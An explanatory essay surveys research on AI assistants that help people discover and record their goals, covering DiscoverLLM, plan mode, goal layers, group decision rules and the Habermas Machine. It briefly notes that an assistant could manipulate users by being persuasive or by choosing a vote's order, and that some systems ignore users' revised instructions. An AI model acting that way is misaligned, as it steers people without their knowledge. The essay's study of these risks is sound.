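If people learn what they want from drafts, it may matter whether they see the drafts together or one by one. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of this in which 33 people, none of them professional designers, made web advertisements for a magazine. Everyone made five trial versions and a final one, with the same time for each. One group received written criticism after each trial version. The other made three versions, received criticism on all three, then made two more and received criticism again. The researchers ran the final advertisements online for 15 days and had advertising professionals and the magazine's editors rate them.

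| | Several versions, then criticism | Criticism after each version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings | 445 | 398 |
| Expert rating, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Average time visitors spent on the magazine's site | 31 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Similarity of a person's own versions, from 1 to 7 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Change in confidence, on a 20-point scale | +2.5 | +0.4 |

People who got criticism after each version tended to keep improving their first idea. Eight of the 17 took the criticism as negative, while nobody in the other group did. Dow and colleagues suggest that someone with several versions can hear criticism of one without feeling that everything has failed. They also cite Tohidi and colleagues' finding that people criticise a design more freely when they see it beside alternatives. A traveller who is shown only one plan may therefore be too polite about it, at least if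 she thinks somebody worked hard on it.

It is less clear why the results were better. The group that made several versions first could compare them, but it also received criticism later, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Variety by itself doesn't seem to explain the gain, because people whose versions differed more did not get more clicks or better ratings. The magazine had also told everyone what it wanted, so the experiment shows that parallel drafts help people meet a goal, but not whether they help people form one.

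Murphy, Floresca and colleagues (2022) point out that making several versions of a physical prototype can take significantly more money and time than making one. A language model can write three alternative plans for a traveller's day in seconds, so most of the effort is in reading them, which the traveller has to do.

### DiscoverLLM and its tree of intents

*DiscoverLLM* turns the idea into a way of training language models. Its simulated users have to discover their goals, whereas earlier ones, such as those used to train CollabLLM to ask questions, have a complete goal from the start and can describe it when asked. Each user's goal is a tree of *intents*, or requirements, with broad ones at the top and more specific ones below. The user starts out knowing only a few of the broad ones and can state only what she has discovered so far.

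Suppose that she asks for a poem with an animal in it. In her tree, "an animal" leads to "a pet", which has two branches, "a cat" and "indoors". Below "a cat" is "a tabby cat". The conversation might go like this, with the reward that the assistant gets for each reply if it keeps the reply short:

| Assistant's reply | What the user discovers | What she can say next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a wolf | Nothing | The animal isn't quite right | 0 |
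| A poem about a dog | A pet | Maybe another kind of pet | 1 |
| Openings about a parrot, a goldfish and a cat on a kitchen chair | A cat, indoors | The cat, in the house | 2 |
| A poem about a tabby cat by the stove | A tabby cat | That's the one | 1 |

In this model, a question helps when it names a possibility. If the assistant had asked "what kind of pet?" after the dog poem, nothing would have changed, because she did not know yet, but asking whether she would like a cat would have led her to discover that she did.

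Related but wrong options also help, but more slowly. The program draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each intent, and each of these options counts 0.25 towards it. One wrong animal therefore has a 25% chance of moving "a pet" to its next stage, and three in the same reply have a 75% chance. The first move makes the intent "emerging", which means the user can only hint at it, perhaps by asking for a smaller animal. The second makes it "discovered". If the options in one reply don't reach the threshold, they still count in later turns.

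The reward for a reply is

R = intents newly discovered − min(0.001 × max(0, length − 250), 1),

where length is in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model produces. A reply of 650 tokens loses 0.4, and one of 1,250 tokens or more loses 1. (In the last stage of training, the penalty starts at 500 tokens.) Because the penalty never exceeds the value of one intent, the assistant can't gain by leaving out an option that would have helped in order to save words.

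The training works as follows:

1. A language model reads a finished story, news article or drawing and lists the specific requirements that it meets. It then makes the list more general in stages and arranges the results into trees. A typical work has five or six trees and about 27 intents.
2. Another language model plays a user with those trees. In every turn, two assistants reply. One has instructions to explore with the user, and the other has none. The conversation continues from the reply with the higher reward, for five turns.
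3. A small model learns to imitate the winning replies.
4. It then learns from pairs of replies to prefer the winner to the loser, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
5. One version, based on the model Qwen3-8B, goes on to hold its own conversations with simulated users and learns from the rewards.

### Results with simulated and real users

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on creative writing. The discovery score counts only intents that some models uncovered and others missed, so a score of 45.2 does not mean the model uncovered 45.2% of everything the user might want.

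| | Discovery score | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2 | 3,410 |
| Original model, told to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 3,010 |
| After imitation (step 3) | 34.9 | 1,590 |
| After preference training (step 4) | 44.0 | 2,870 |
| After its own conversations (step 5) | 45.2 | 2,050 |

The original model nearly always wrote one draft and kept revising it. After imitation, it tended to make the opposite mistake, offering more options every turn, and did no better. The later versions moved between offering options and developing one of them. That makes sense given the tree, because a user can't discover that she wants a tabby until she or the assistant has settled on a cat.

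CollabLLM, which was trained to ask clarifying questions, scored lower than the Llama model it was built from, by 0.9 points on creative writing (37.3 against 38.2), 3.3 on articles and 2.6 on drawings. It asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, because the researchers had designed those users to have unformed goals. The result shows what happens when users have unformed goals, but it is little evidence of how many real users have them.

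DiscoverLLM's advantage was uneven. On articles, the best trained version of Llama only matched the original model. *DiscoverLLM* explains that articles share conventions which the user wants met first, but the trained model varied those conventions. Results were also mixed on ten travel plans, a kind of task not used in training. One trained version of Llama scored 63.2, against the original's 57.8, but another scored 54.7.

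The simulator may also favour models that show several options, because it gives credit for near misses. The researchers tested this by tripling that credit and by having other language models play the user. The trained Llama model stayed ahead of the best alternative by 6–9% on average, so the gain probably doesn't depend on one setting, though every version of the simulator still had a tree.

The results with real people were less impressive. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with the trained Qwen model, the original, or the original with instructions to help them explore. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the instructed one. If each group had 25 people, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Ratings of the trained model were higher early on, by the third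 turn, when one would expect options to help. Some participants wrote that it had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it removed an idea completely when asked to adjust it.

### Revealing a preference or creating one

*DiscoverLLM* assumes that people's intents only become more specific, so once the user has discovered that she wants a cat, she never goes back to the wolf. The researchers found reversals in only four of the 75 conversations. In one, a user asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme.

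That is a low rate, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and produced short pieces of writing that nobody had to use afterwards. A language model also picked out possible reversals for the researchers to check, so any it missed went uncounted. Dorst and Cross's designers worked ten times as long on a harder problem, and one of them enlarged the task, then reduced it again when time ran short. The tree follows Flower and Hayes's hierarchy of goals, but they expected writers to replace major goals, and the tree doesn't allow that.

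The other assumption is harder to check. The simulated user can only discover intents that are already in her tree, and the tree comes from a finished work, so details like the tabby cat were there before the conversation started. In effect, her goal is tacit rather than unformed. The results are therefore good evidence that showing options helps with tacit goals, but weaker evidence that it helps with goals people have not formed, because no assistant in these tests could lead the user to want something new.

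*DiscoverLLM* acknowledges this and says that an assistant would have more influence over people who start without any direction. Petra's case suggests that this influence could be large. She ended up with a school built around its gallery because her teacher drew it that way, and another teacher might have drawn something else that she liked just as well. Counting reversals wouldn't reveal this influence, because a person who wanted whatever she saw first and never changed her mind would count as a success. Researchers would have to show similar people different options and see whether they end up wanting different things.

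In training, the program gives a reward only for intents that are in the tree. If the reward instead depended on how often real people took up the assistant's ideas, the assistant could score well by being persuasive.

### What an option has to show

A traveller will learn little from three plans if she can't see how they differ. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts the things a person may care about by the help she needs to form a view on them. Someone buying hiking boots can give her budget if asked, but she may have to see some boots before she knows which style she likes. If she has never heard of lug depth, which affects what ground she can safely walk on, she needs an explanation before she can decide what depth she wants.

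They tested this with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody stated all ten preferences without help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. But any written answer counted, so some people may have written something just to move on.

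Saracay and colleagues then had five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, help simulated shoppers who needed the same kinds of help. The models asked many questions and showed products, but didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. They also tended to describe products by the features that the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, shoppers working with GPT-4.1-mini formed 61% of their possible preferences instead of 44%, and picked the right product 46% of the time instead of 36%. A real shopper would not read dozens of features per product, so an assistant should mention a few that she hasn't considered. For the day trip, it might point out that one plan involves an hour of queuing and another has nowhere to sit down.

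An assistant can also show people how options could vary. *DimSteer* (2026) gives writers controls for qualities such as how warm or direct a message is. A writer who would never have thought to ask for a less deferential email may realise she wants one when she sees a control for deference.

### Getting stuck on the first good draft

Options can also narrow what people consider. Designers call this *fixation*, and several of Dow and colleagues' participants described it, including one who "pretty much stuck with the same idea". A polished draft from an AI system may make fixation worse, because it looks finished and settles many details that the person never thought about. *DiscoverLLM* raises the concern that people struggle to move away from complete, polished results, citing work by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) on generative AI and design fixation. Kreminski and Chung have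 the same worry about their storytelling tool. If the traveller's first plan is a polished hour-by-hour tour of the Louvre, she may spend the afternoon adjusting it and never ask herself whether she wanted to visit a museum.

One answer is to keep early options rough. Kreminski and Chung have begun to experiment with starting a story by quickly showing users a mixture of keywords, names, images and colours to keep or reject, which sets a mood without fixing a plot. *DiscoverLLM* likewise recommends exploring in small steps before producing anything complete, but its trained model doesn't always do so. In one published example, about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the chief executive, both the trained model and the original model began with a draft of the story. When the user sounded unsure, the trained model offered three directions, and the user realised that they wanted a cyberpunk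 setting and stolen technology. The original model went on changing small details. Offering alternatives late was still better than not offering them, but it relies on the user saying that something is wrong, which a user who has become attached to the first draft may not do.

Offering several options is also of little use if they are nearly the same. Suppose that each plan has a 30% chance of containing something that interests the traveller. The chance that at least one does is 66% with three independent plans, but stays close to 30% with three versions of the same plan. *DiscoverLLM* reports that even when its models offered alternatives, these often lacked enough variety to help, and one participant called them "a bit standardised".

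People's own ideas can be just as uniform. All nine of Dorst and Cross's designers thought that collecting newspapers separately was an original idea that would beat the competition, and 21 students given the same task in an earlier study had thought of it too. So the traveller might not come up with a wider range of plans by herself. But the designers turned the shared idea into quite different products, from a rack on the bin to a system for the whole train. If many travellers use the same assistant, they may get similar plans as well as similar ideas.

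Asking for as much variety as possible isn't the solution either. In Dow and colleagues' experiment, people with some design experience made more similar advertisements than beginners did and got better results, presumably because they knew which ideas to skip. The traveller needs options that vary in whatever she hasn't decided. If she already knows that she wants a slow day outdoors, she will learn more about her preferences from comparing a park, a river walk and a market than from comparing a park, a nightclub and a museum.

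## Writing goals down where people can check and change them

A traveller who compares a park, a river walk and a market may realise that she wants to sit down often and doesn't much care about sights. With most assistants, that discovery gets lost in a long chat or becomes part of an estimate inside the model that she can't see. Some researchers think it should go into a record that she and the assistant can both see and change.

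Writing goals down might help people catch an assistant's mistakes sooner. The assistant that watched a traveller choose four museums in the rain became 98% sure that she preferred museums, and she couldn't have known this until it booked a fifth one in the sunshine. If it had written "prefers museums" where she could see it, she could have corrected it in seconds. A written record can also last from one conversation to the next, so she doesn't have to explain again that she is vegan.

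### The goal layer

In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration*, Gaia Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose a record of this kind, which they call a goal layer. They have office work in mind but think it might also suit personal goals, for example in health or education. Each goal has an entry that answers seven questions. For a visit to the Louvre, the entry might look like this:

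| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does she want? | Two hours in the Louvre |
| Who is responsible? | The traveller |
| Who else is involved? | Her companion, who would rather sit by the river |
| When? | Saturday at 2 pm |
| Where? | The museum, and the app that holds the tickets |
| Why? | To stay out of the rain, and perhaps to see famous paintings |
| How? | Book tickets, then take the metro |

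If an answer is blank, the assistant may need to ask about it. Asking why links a goal to the broader goals it serves, and asking how links it to the smaller ones that lead to it. These links form a graph, which need not be a tree because one activity can serve several purposes and one purpose can be achieved in several ways.

Each entry also has a status (in progress, completed or abandoned), a history of changes, and a mark that distinguishes what the person wrote from what the AI system proposed. Molinaro and colleagues separate goals the person has endorsed from goals the system has only inferred. The system should offer inferred goals as candidates for the person to accept, change or reject. People may need such suggestions because they overlook some of their own goals. In a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney, which Molinaro and colleagues cite, people often left out objectives that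 they later recognised as important.

### How the record changes a decision

Suppose the traveller's record contains five entries:

| Goal | Purpose it serves | Written by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come home rested | – | Traveller | Endorsed |
| Have a long lunch near the river | Come home rested | Traveller | Endorsed |
| Stay out of the rain | Come home rested | Traveller | Endorsed |
| See famous paintings | – | Assistant, after four museum choices | Inferred |
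| Visit the Louvre at 2 pm | Stay out of the rain, perhaps see famous paintings | Traveller | Endorsed |

Then the Louvre runs out of tickets. An assistant that knows only about the 2 pm visit would look for the closest substitute, probably another large museum. An assistant with the graph can see that the only purpose she has endorsed for the visit is staying dry. It could therefore consider a covered arcade with cafés, two minutes from lunch, which would also be more restful. But if she wants to see paintings, the arcade is a poor substitute.

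The two possible purposes lead to different plans, so the assistant asks whether she chose the Louvre for its paintings. She says she only wanted to get out of the rain. The assistant suggests the arcade and removes "see famous paintings" from her current goals so that it won't book another museum when the rain stops.

The example follows Molinaro and colleagues' advice on using the layer. The assistant should retrieve only the goals relevant to a request and use them in concrete decisions. It should show the person any interpretation that changes the plan, ask when different interpretations would lead to very different commitments, and propose changes to the record as new information comes in. The improvement depends on one entry the traveller wrote herself. Without "stay out of the rain", the assistant would still be 98% sure about museums and would have no reason to ask.

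The goal layer is only a proposal, and Molinaro and colleagues report no trial of it. But researchers have tested tools that record some of what it would contain.

### Agreeing on a plan before the work starts

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor have a *plan mode*, in which the user and the assistant agree on a plan before the assistant changes anything. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a version for Microsoft Excel. The assistant asks clarifying questions and then writes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit, reorder or delete steps, and can run the first few before deciding on the rest.

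Twenty-four people did one task with plan mode and a similar one with an assistant that started work immediately. Half of them made a budget and a schedule, and the other half chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

| | Plan mode | No plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements that came from answering questions | 37% | 1% |
| New requirements that came after seeing the assistant's work | 10% | 35% |
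| Average number of turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Average time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| People very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

People answered 88 of the assistant's 99 questions. With plan mode, they stated about as many different requirements as without it, but they stated more of them before the assistant started work. The finished spreadsheets had similar features. Planning therefore reduced later corrections but did not clearly improve the result.

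Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first version of the plan, and only two edited it directly. Yet 14 spoke well of being able to edit it, and participants generally preferred plan mode. Kumar and colleagues argue that feeling in control is valuable even if people rarely exercise that control. They also warn that people who answer whatever the assistant asks and then accept its plan may end up with the assistant's idea of what is important.

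Plan mode was less popular with people who worked out their requirements as they went along. Nine participants added requirements in both conditions after seeing the spreadsheet, and they were more neutral about plan mode than the others. One participant preferred working without a plan because "you can just change your mind on the fly".

### Changing the plan halfway

A plan is less restrictive if people can change it after seeing some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor for researchers built around this idea. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the assistant proposes a plan underneath it. She can assign each step to herself or to the assistant, run the steps one at a time, correct the results and rewrite the remaining steps. If her changes make later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

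Sixteen researchers used Cocoa on one question from their own projects and a chatbot based on the same model on another. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the assistant was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or usefulness. The researchers spent 34% of the session just reading output with Cocoa and 54% with the chatbot.

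They also edited 28 of the 86 steps, so they made more use of the plan than the people working in Excel did. One likely reason is that they had intermediate results to react to, on a question they cared about. But the study compared Cocoa only with a chatbot, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the plan itself or from being able to run it in stages.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. Most had given every step to the assistant in the lab, but in their own work they kept more for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and working out what was new about a project. Feng and colleagues report that people in both studies changed their plans after early results made it clearer what they wanted to explore. Some wished Cocoa had kept the old steps instead of replacing them. A few who were brainstorming preferred to plan only one step at a time. A traveller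 with an unformed goal might likewise plan the morning, decide about the afternoon over lunch, and keep the abandoned Louvre visit in the record in case it rains.

### Checking replies against the goals

In a long conversation, a chatbot may fail to follow a requirement the user stated early on. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat tool that helps people notice this. A second language model lists the goals in the user's messages and merges them with earlier ones. It then marks whether each reply meets, contradicts or ignores each goal. Clicking a mark shows the reason for it and the passages that support it.

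Twenty people used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses. One boss wanted casual language and rich imagery, while the other wanted formal language and plain facts. Half of the participants had OnGoal's marks, and the other half could see only the list of goals. Those with the marks reported less mental demand and rated the effort of reviewing their progress at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2 among the others. But by OnGoal's own count, the chatbot's replies met no more of the six goals, averaging 3.7 with the marks and 3.8 without.

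The researchers chose the six goals in advance and switched off the controls for changing them, so the study tested tracking goals but not revising them. It also showed that people can agree on a goal but disagree about whether a reply meets it. Participants rated the accuracy of OnGoal's marks at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for its lists of goals, and one complained of "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". A traveller may agree that her goal is "a restful day" but disagree with the assistant that a plan with five stops is restful. Coscia and colleagues recommend letting users correct such judgments too.

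### Prompts to think about the goal

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether it helps people to spell out their goal before the AI starts writing. In it, 297 people wrote two briefs with a chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half had to fill in a form after making their request. The form asked about the message, the reader, the intended effect on the reader, the main purpose and the level of detail. A second form suggested ways to divide up the task. Nobody had the forms for the second brief.

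| | Forms for the first brief | No forms |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload during the first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Time on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Clarity and structure of instructions for the second brief, out of 39 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled the topic of the first brief three days later | 65% | 46% |

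A language model scored the briefs with no indication of which group had written them. The group with the forms scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the first brief and 0.21 higher on the second. A difference of 0.29 means a randomly chosen brief from that group had about a 58% chance of outscoring one from the other group. Human raters scored 117 of the briefs, ten of which served as examples for the language model. Their scores for the other 107 were also higher for the group with the forms on both tasks. The evidence on memory is weaker, because only 159 people returned for that test, and Kewenig and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

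Part of the gain remained after the forms were removed, so it can't all have come from giving the chatbot a better record. People also seem to have learned to work out what they wanted and say so. But those with the forms rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. In Excel, people liked planning although their results were no better, so how much users like a tool is a poor guide to whether it improves their work. The eleven extra minutes may be worthwhile for planning a week's holiday, but not for a small decision like what to have for lunch.

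### Criteria that change while people judge

With forms like these, people have to describe a good result before they have seen one. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that this can be the wrong order. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The developer selects or writes criteria and marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match those marks.

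Nine experienced developers tried it on a program that picks out well-known people and other entities from tweets. As they marked more outputs, they redefined their criteria and added new ones. Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for the way judging outputs changes the criteria people judge them by. Two developers marked some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting.

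The study was small and covered one main task, but its participants were experts with a fairly clear goal. A traveller who is still deciding what she wants has even more reason than they did to revise her criteria. When she does, her earlier judgments may need revising too. Suppose she rejects three plans because they have no museum, and the fourth makes her realise she doesn't need one. If the record includes her reasons, the assistant can bring back the first three.

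### Helping designers use AI tools

Being able to edit a goal is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to express it in the software's terms. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) watched trained designers use AI design tools for the first time. Seven of them designed a bracket for a ship's engine. They had to describe the forces on it and the spaces it must leave free, and the software generated shapes. All seven were used to designing similar parts, but only one produced a bracket that met both the structural and the shape requirements.

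Some brackets were too weak or too heavy, and others left no room for the bolts. The designers knew that bolts need space but didn't always know how to specify it. They also had trouble telling whether an odd shape was deliberate or a mistake, and which setting had caused it. One designer saw that the bolts probably wouldn't fit but accepted the design because the software had produced it. Those who did better tested the tools' limits early, tried to explain what they saw, and sketched possible solutions.

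In a second study, human guides helped people who were new to the tools. Step-by-step instructions, suggestions of other goals to try, and prompts to reflect on the design all worked well. The guides also pointed at things and drew on the screen. Designers wanted to discuss their goals with the software in this way, and wanted it to understand the context of their work. This suggests that a goal record should accept ordinary language and sketches, and show which entry led to which feature of the result. The traveller could then click on a long walk in her plan and see that it came from "avoid the metro".

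### The burdens and risks of keeping a record

A record can become out of date. A traveller who wrote "nothing before noon" when she was jet-lagged may be up at seven by the third day. Dates and a history of changes would help the assistant recognise old entries, and it could suggest a revision when her behaviour no longer fits them. But that means inferring her goals from her behaviour, which brings back the problems of inference. Molinaro and colleagues point out that most of the evidence is about what a person has already done, while goals are about what they want next. Even an up-to-date record may not be enough, because some AI systems keep following instructions that the user has since revised.

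Keeping the record up to date also takes work, and the Excel study suggests many people won't do it. The assistant could make most updates itself and ask only about important ones. But the record might then fill up with entries nobody has checked, and people are less likely to act on goals an AI system wrote for them. Marking who wrote each entry makes unchecked entries less dangerous. For example, the assistant could base suggestions on them but require an endorsed entry before spending money.

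A more basic objection is that writing a goal down too early can fix it before the person has explored enough. Criteria drift and the complaints about plan mode both support this. Molinaro and colleagues reply that exploratory work may need goals that stay deliberately provisional. That seems right, as long as the software allows an entry such as "food or art, not decided" and doesn't require her to complete it. When a goal is unformed, it also makes sense to show her options first and then write down what she learns from them.

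The record could also expose people to surveillance. An employer could see who is responsible for each goal, when it is due and which goals somebody has abandoned. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to excessive monitoring, and that the record could be used to dictate what workers pursue. They call for limits on who can see each goal, and say that an inferred goal should not automatically have the same status as an endorsed one. But they don't specify who would set or enforce these limits, and employers usually control the software their staff use. A worker who expects her manager to read the record has good reason to leave out her doubts and half-formed ideas, which are among the things an assistant most needs to know.

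## Reaching a decision when people disagree about the goal

Three friends, Nora, Tom and Iris, want to spend their one free afternoon together. Suppose that their assistant has an accurate record of what each of them wants, and that those wishes don't change, though people's answers about what they want often do.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Museum | Park | Shopping |
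| Tom | Park | Shopping | Museum |
| Iris | Shopping | Museum | Park |

The assistant knows how Nora, Tom and Iris each rank the options, but it still doesn't know where they should go. A vote won't settle it, because every option loses to another by two votes to one. Nora and Iris prefer the museum to the park, Nora and Tom prefer the park to shopping, and Tom and Iris prefer shopping to the museum.

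The assistant could hold two votes, one after the other, but the order would decide the result. If the first vote is between the museum and the park, the museum wins and then loses to shopping. Starting with the park and shopping leads to the museum, and starting with shopping and the museum leads to the park. An assistant that chooses the order therefore chooses the destination, perhaps without anyone noticing. Understanding Nora, Tom or Iris better wouldn't change this, because the problem comes from how their preferences combine.

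### Arrow's theorem

Another voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of a certain kind has a serious flaw. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and four conditions that such a rule should meet:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
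- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, as the three friends found. Counting points, with two for a first choice and one for a second, fails the third condition. All three options currently tie on three points. If Iris moves shopping below the museum, the museum rises to four points and overtakes the park, although nobody has changed how they rank the museum against the park.

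Many groups never have this problem. If three people rank three options, and each person is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, the chance that majority preferences form a cycle is only 1 in 18. But whoever builds an assistant for groups still has to decide which condition to give up.

Arrow's rules use nothing except rankings. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, quote the economist Amartya Sen, who concluded that group decisions need a broader base of information. One candidate is how strongly people feel. Suppose the friends score each option out of 10:

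| | Museum | Park | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Tom | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Iris | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | 20 | 14 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The museum has the highest total, but the park leaves the least satisfied person better off, so the assistant still needs a view of what is fair. People can also exaggerate their scores. If Tom lowers his score for the museum from 2 to 0, its total falls to 19 and he gets the park. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give such exaggeration as a reason to prefer rankings. They also question weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's.

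Language models have made it easier to use other kinds of information, such as options that nobody had listed and the reasons behind people's rankings.

### Giving each group its share

Voting usually starts from a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could only choose between staying in the European Union and leaving it, even if something in between would have had more support. A language model can write new options and use what each person has written to estimate how much that person would like them.

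Fish and colleagues use both abilities to summarise a group's opinions in a few statements, which may contradict one another. With 100 people and five statements, the method works as follows:

1. The model looks for the statement that at least 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. The method matches this statement to the 20 people who like it most and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the search among the other 80, and continues until it has five statements.

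This gives a large enough minority some protection, though some of its members may still do badly. Suppose 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellent". At least one of them will get a statement they rate that highly or higher. All 20 are still in the pool until the method sets aside the first of them, so the search must find a statement that at least 20 people rate excellent or higher, and that first person gets it. The other 19 have no such guarantee, because the group is no longer complete once the first person is set aside.

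The proof assumes that the language model makes no mistakes. In a follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) showed that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their method also lets organisers limit the total length of the statements, and divides the space in proportion to support. If nine out of ten people hold one view and the other person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the majority view should get nine tenths of the text.

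Fish and colleagues used their method to produce five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents about abortion policy. A second sample of 100 people then judged the statements. The researchers matched each person to one statement, in groups of equal size, and 84 people said theirs captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Only one felt less than well represented. That is a good result on such a divisive subject, but each person had to accept only one of the five statements. The statements conflict, so they don't settle what the policy should be.

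The same principle could guide a decision. If a tour guide has 40 tourists and four afternoons, any ten tourists who want the same thing have a claim to one afternoon. But the guarantee assumes that each person cares only about the statement matched to them. Unless the guide split the group, each tourist would also have to sit through the afternoons chosen for others.

### The Habermas Machine

Sometimes a group needs a single answer that everyone can accept. Some human mediators find one by talking to each side in private and then making a proposal. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI system to do this. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In groups of about five, the procedure was:

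1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show.
5. People rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
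6. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and people rank those.
7. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which gives larger majorities more weight, so it can usually find a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Arrow's theorem still applies to it, and for Nora, Tom and Iris it would return a tie. Step 2 is more likely to help them, because the machine might suggest a street market beside a sculpture garden, which all three might like more than their second choices.

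The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. One experiment, with 439 participants in 75 groups, compared the machine with human mediators. Each human mediator was a randomly chosen member of the group, who received instructions but wasn't a professional, and who could earn a bonus if the others preferred their statements. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were slightly longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside readers rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the two kinds summarised people's opinions didn't differ significantly.

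Criticism improved the statements. In three large samples, people chose the revised version 64–68% of the time. They might have valued the revised version more simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

People also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a split of four against one counts as 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But groups also seemed to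 converge when they had preferred a human mediator's statement, so the private mediation may matter more than the AI.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the mediator produced agreement by siding with the majority. They measured where each statement stood between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions carried a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

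Finally, 200 people representative of the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects took part in an online citizens' assembly over three weeks. Agreement within groups rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony, which citizens' assemblies normally include, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on something false.

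### Asking which values are wiser

People's positions can conflict more than the reasons behind them. Nora may want to visit the museum because she likes to learn about a city, Tom may want the park because he wants time to talk, and Iris may want the shops because she promised her daughter a present. If all three decide that time to talk matters most on a rare trip together, they can plan for that goal and may find somewhere to buy the present on the way.

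Klingefjord and colleagues built a method around this idea. Their aim was to find out how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, and they tried it with 500 people who represented the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The method works as follows:

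1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what should matter in the answer. If the person replies with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to.
2. It writes the result on a *values card*. "Igniting Curiosity", for example, tells the chatbot to look for signs that the user is really curious.
3. The method merges cards that describe the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
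5. If most people agree, the method draws an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the situation in which it applies. The arrows form a *moral graph*.
6. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links, ranks the values. A value does well if people find it wiser than others that also rank highly.

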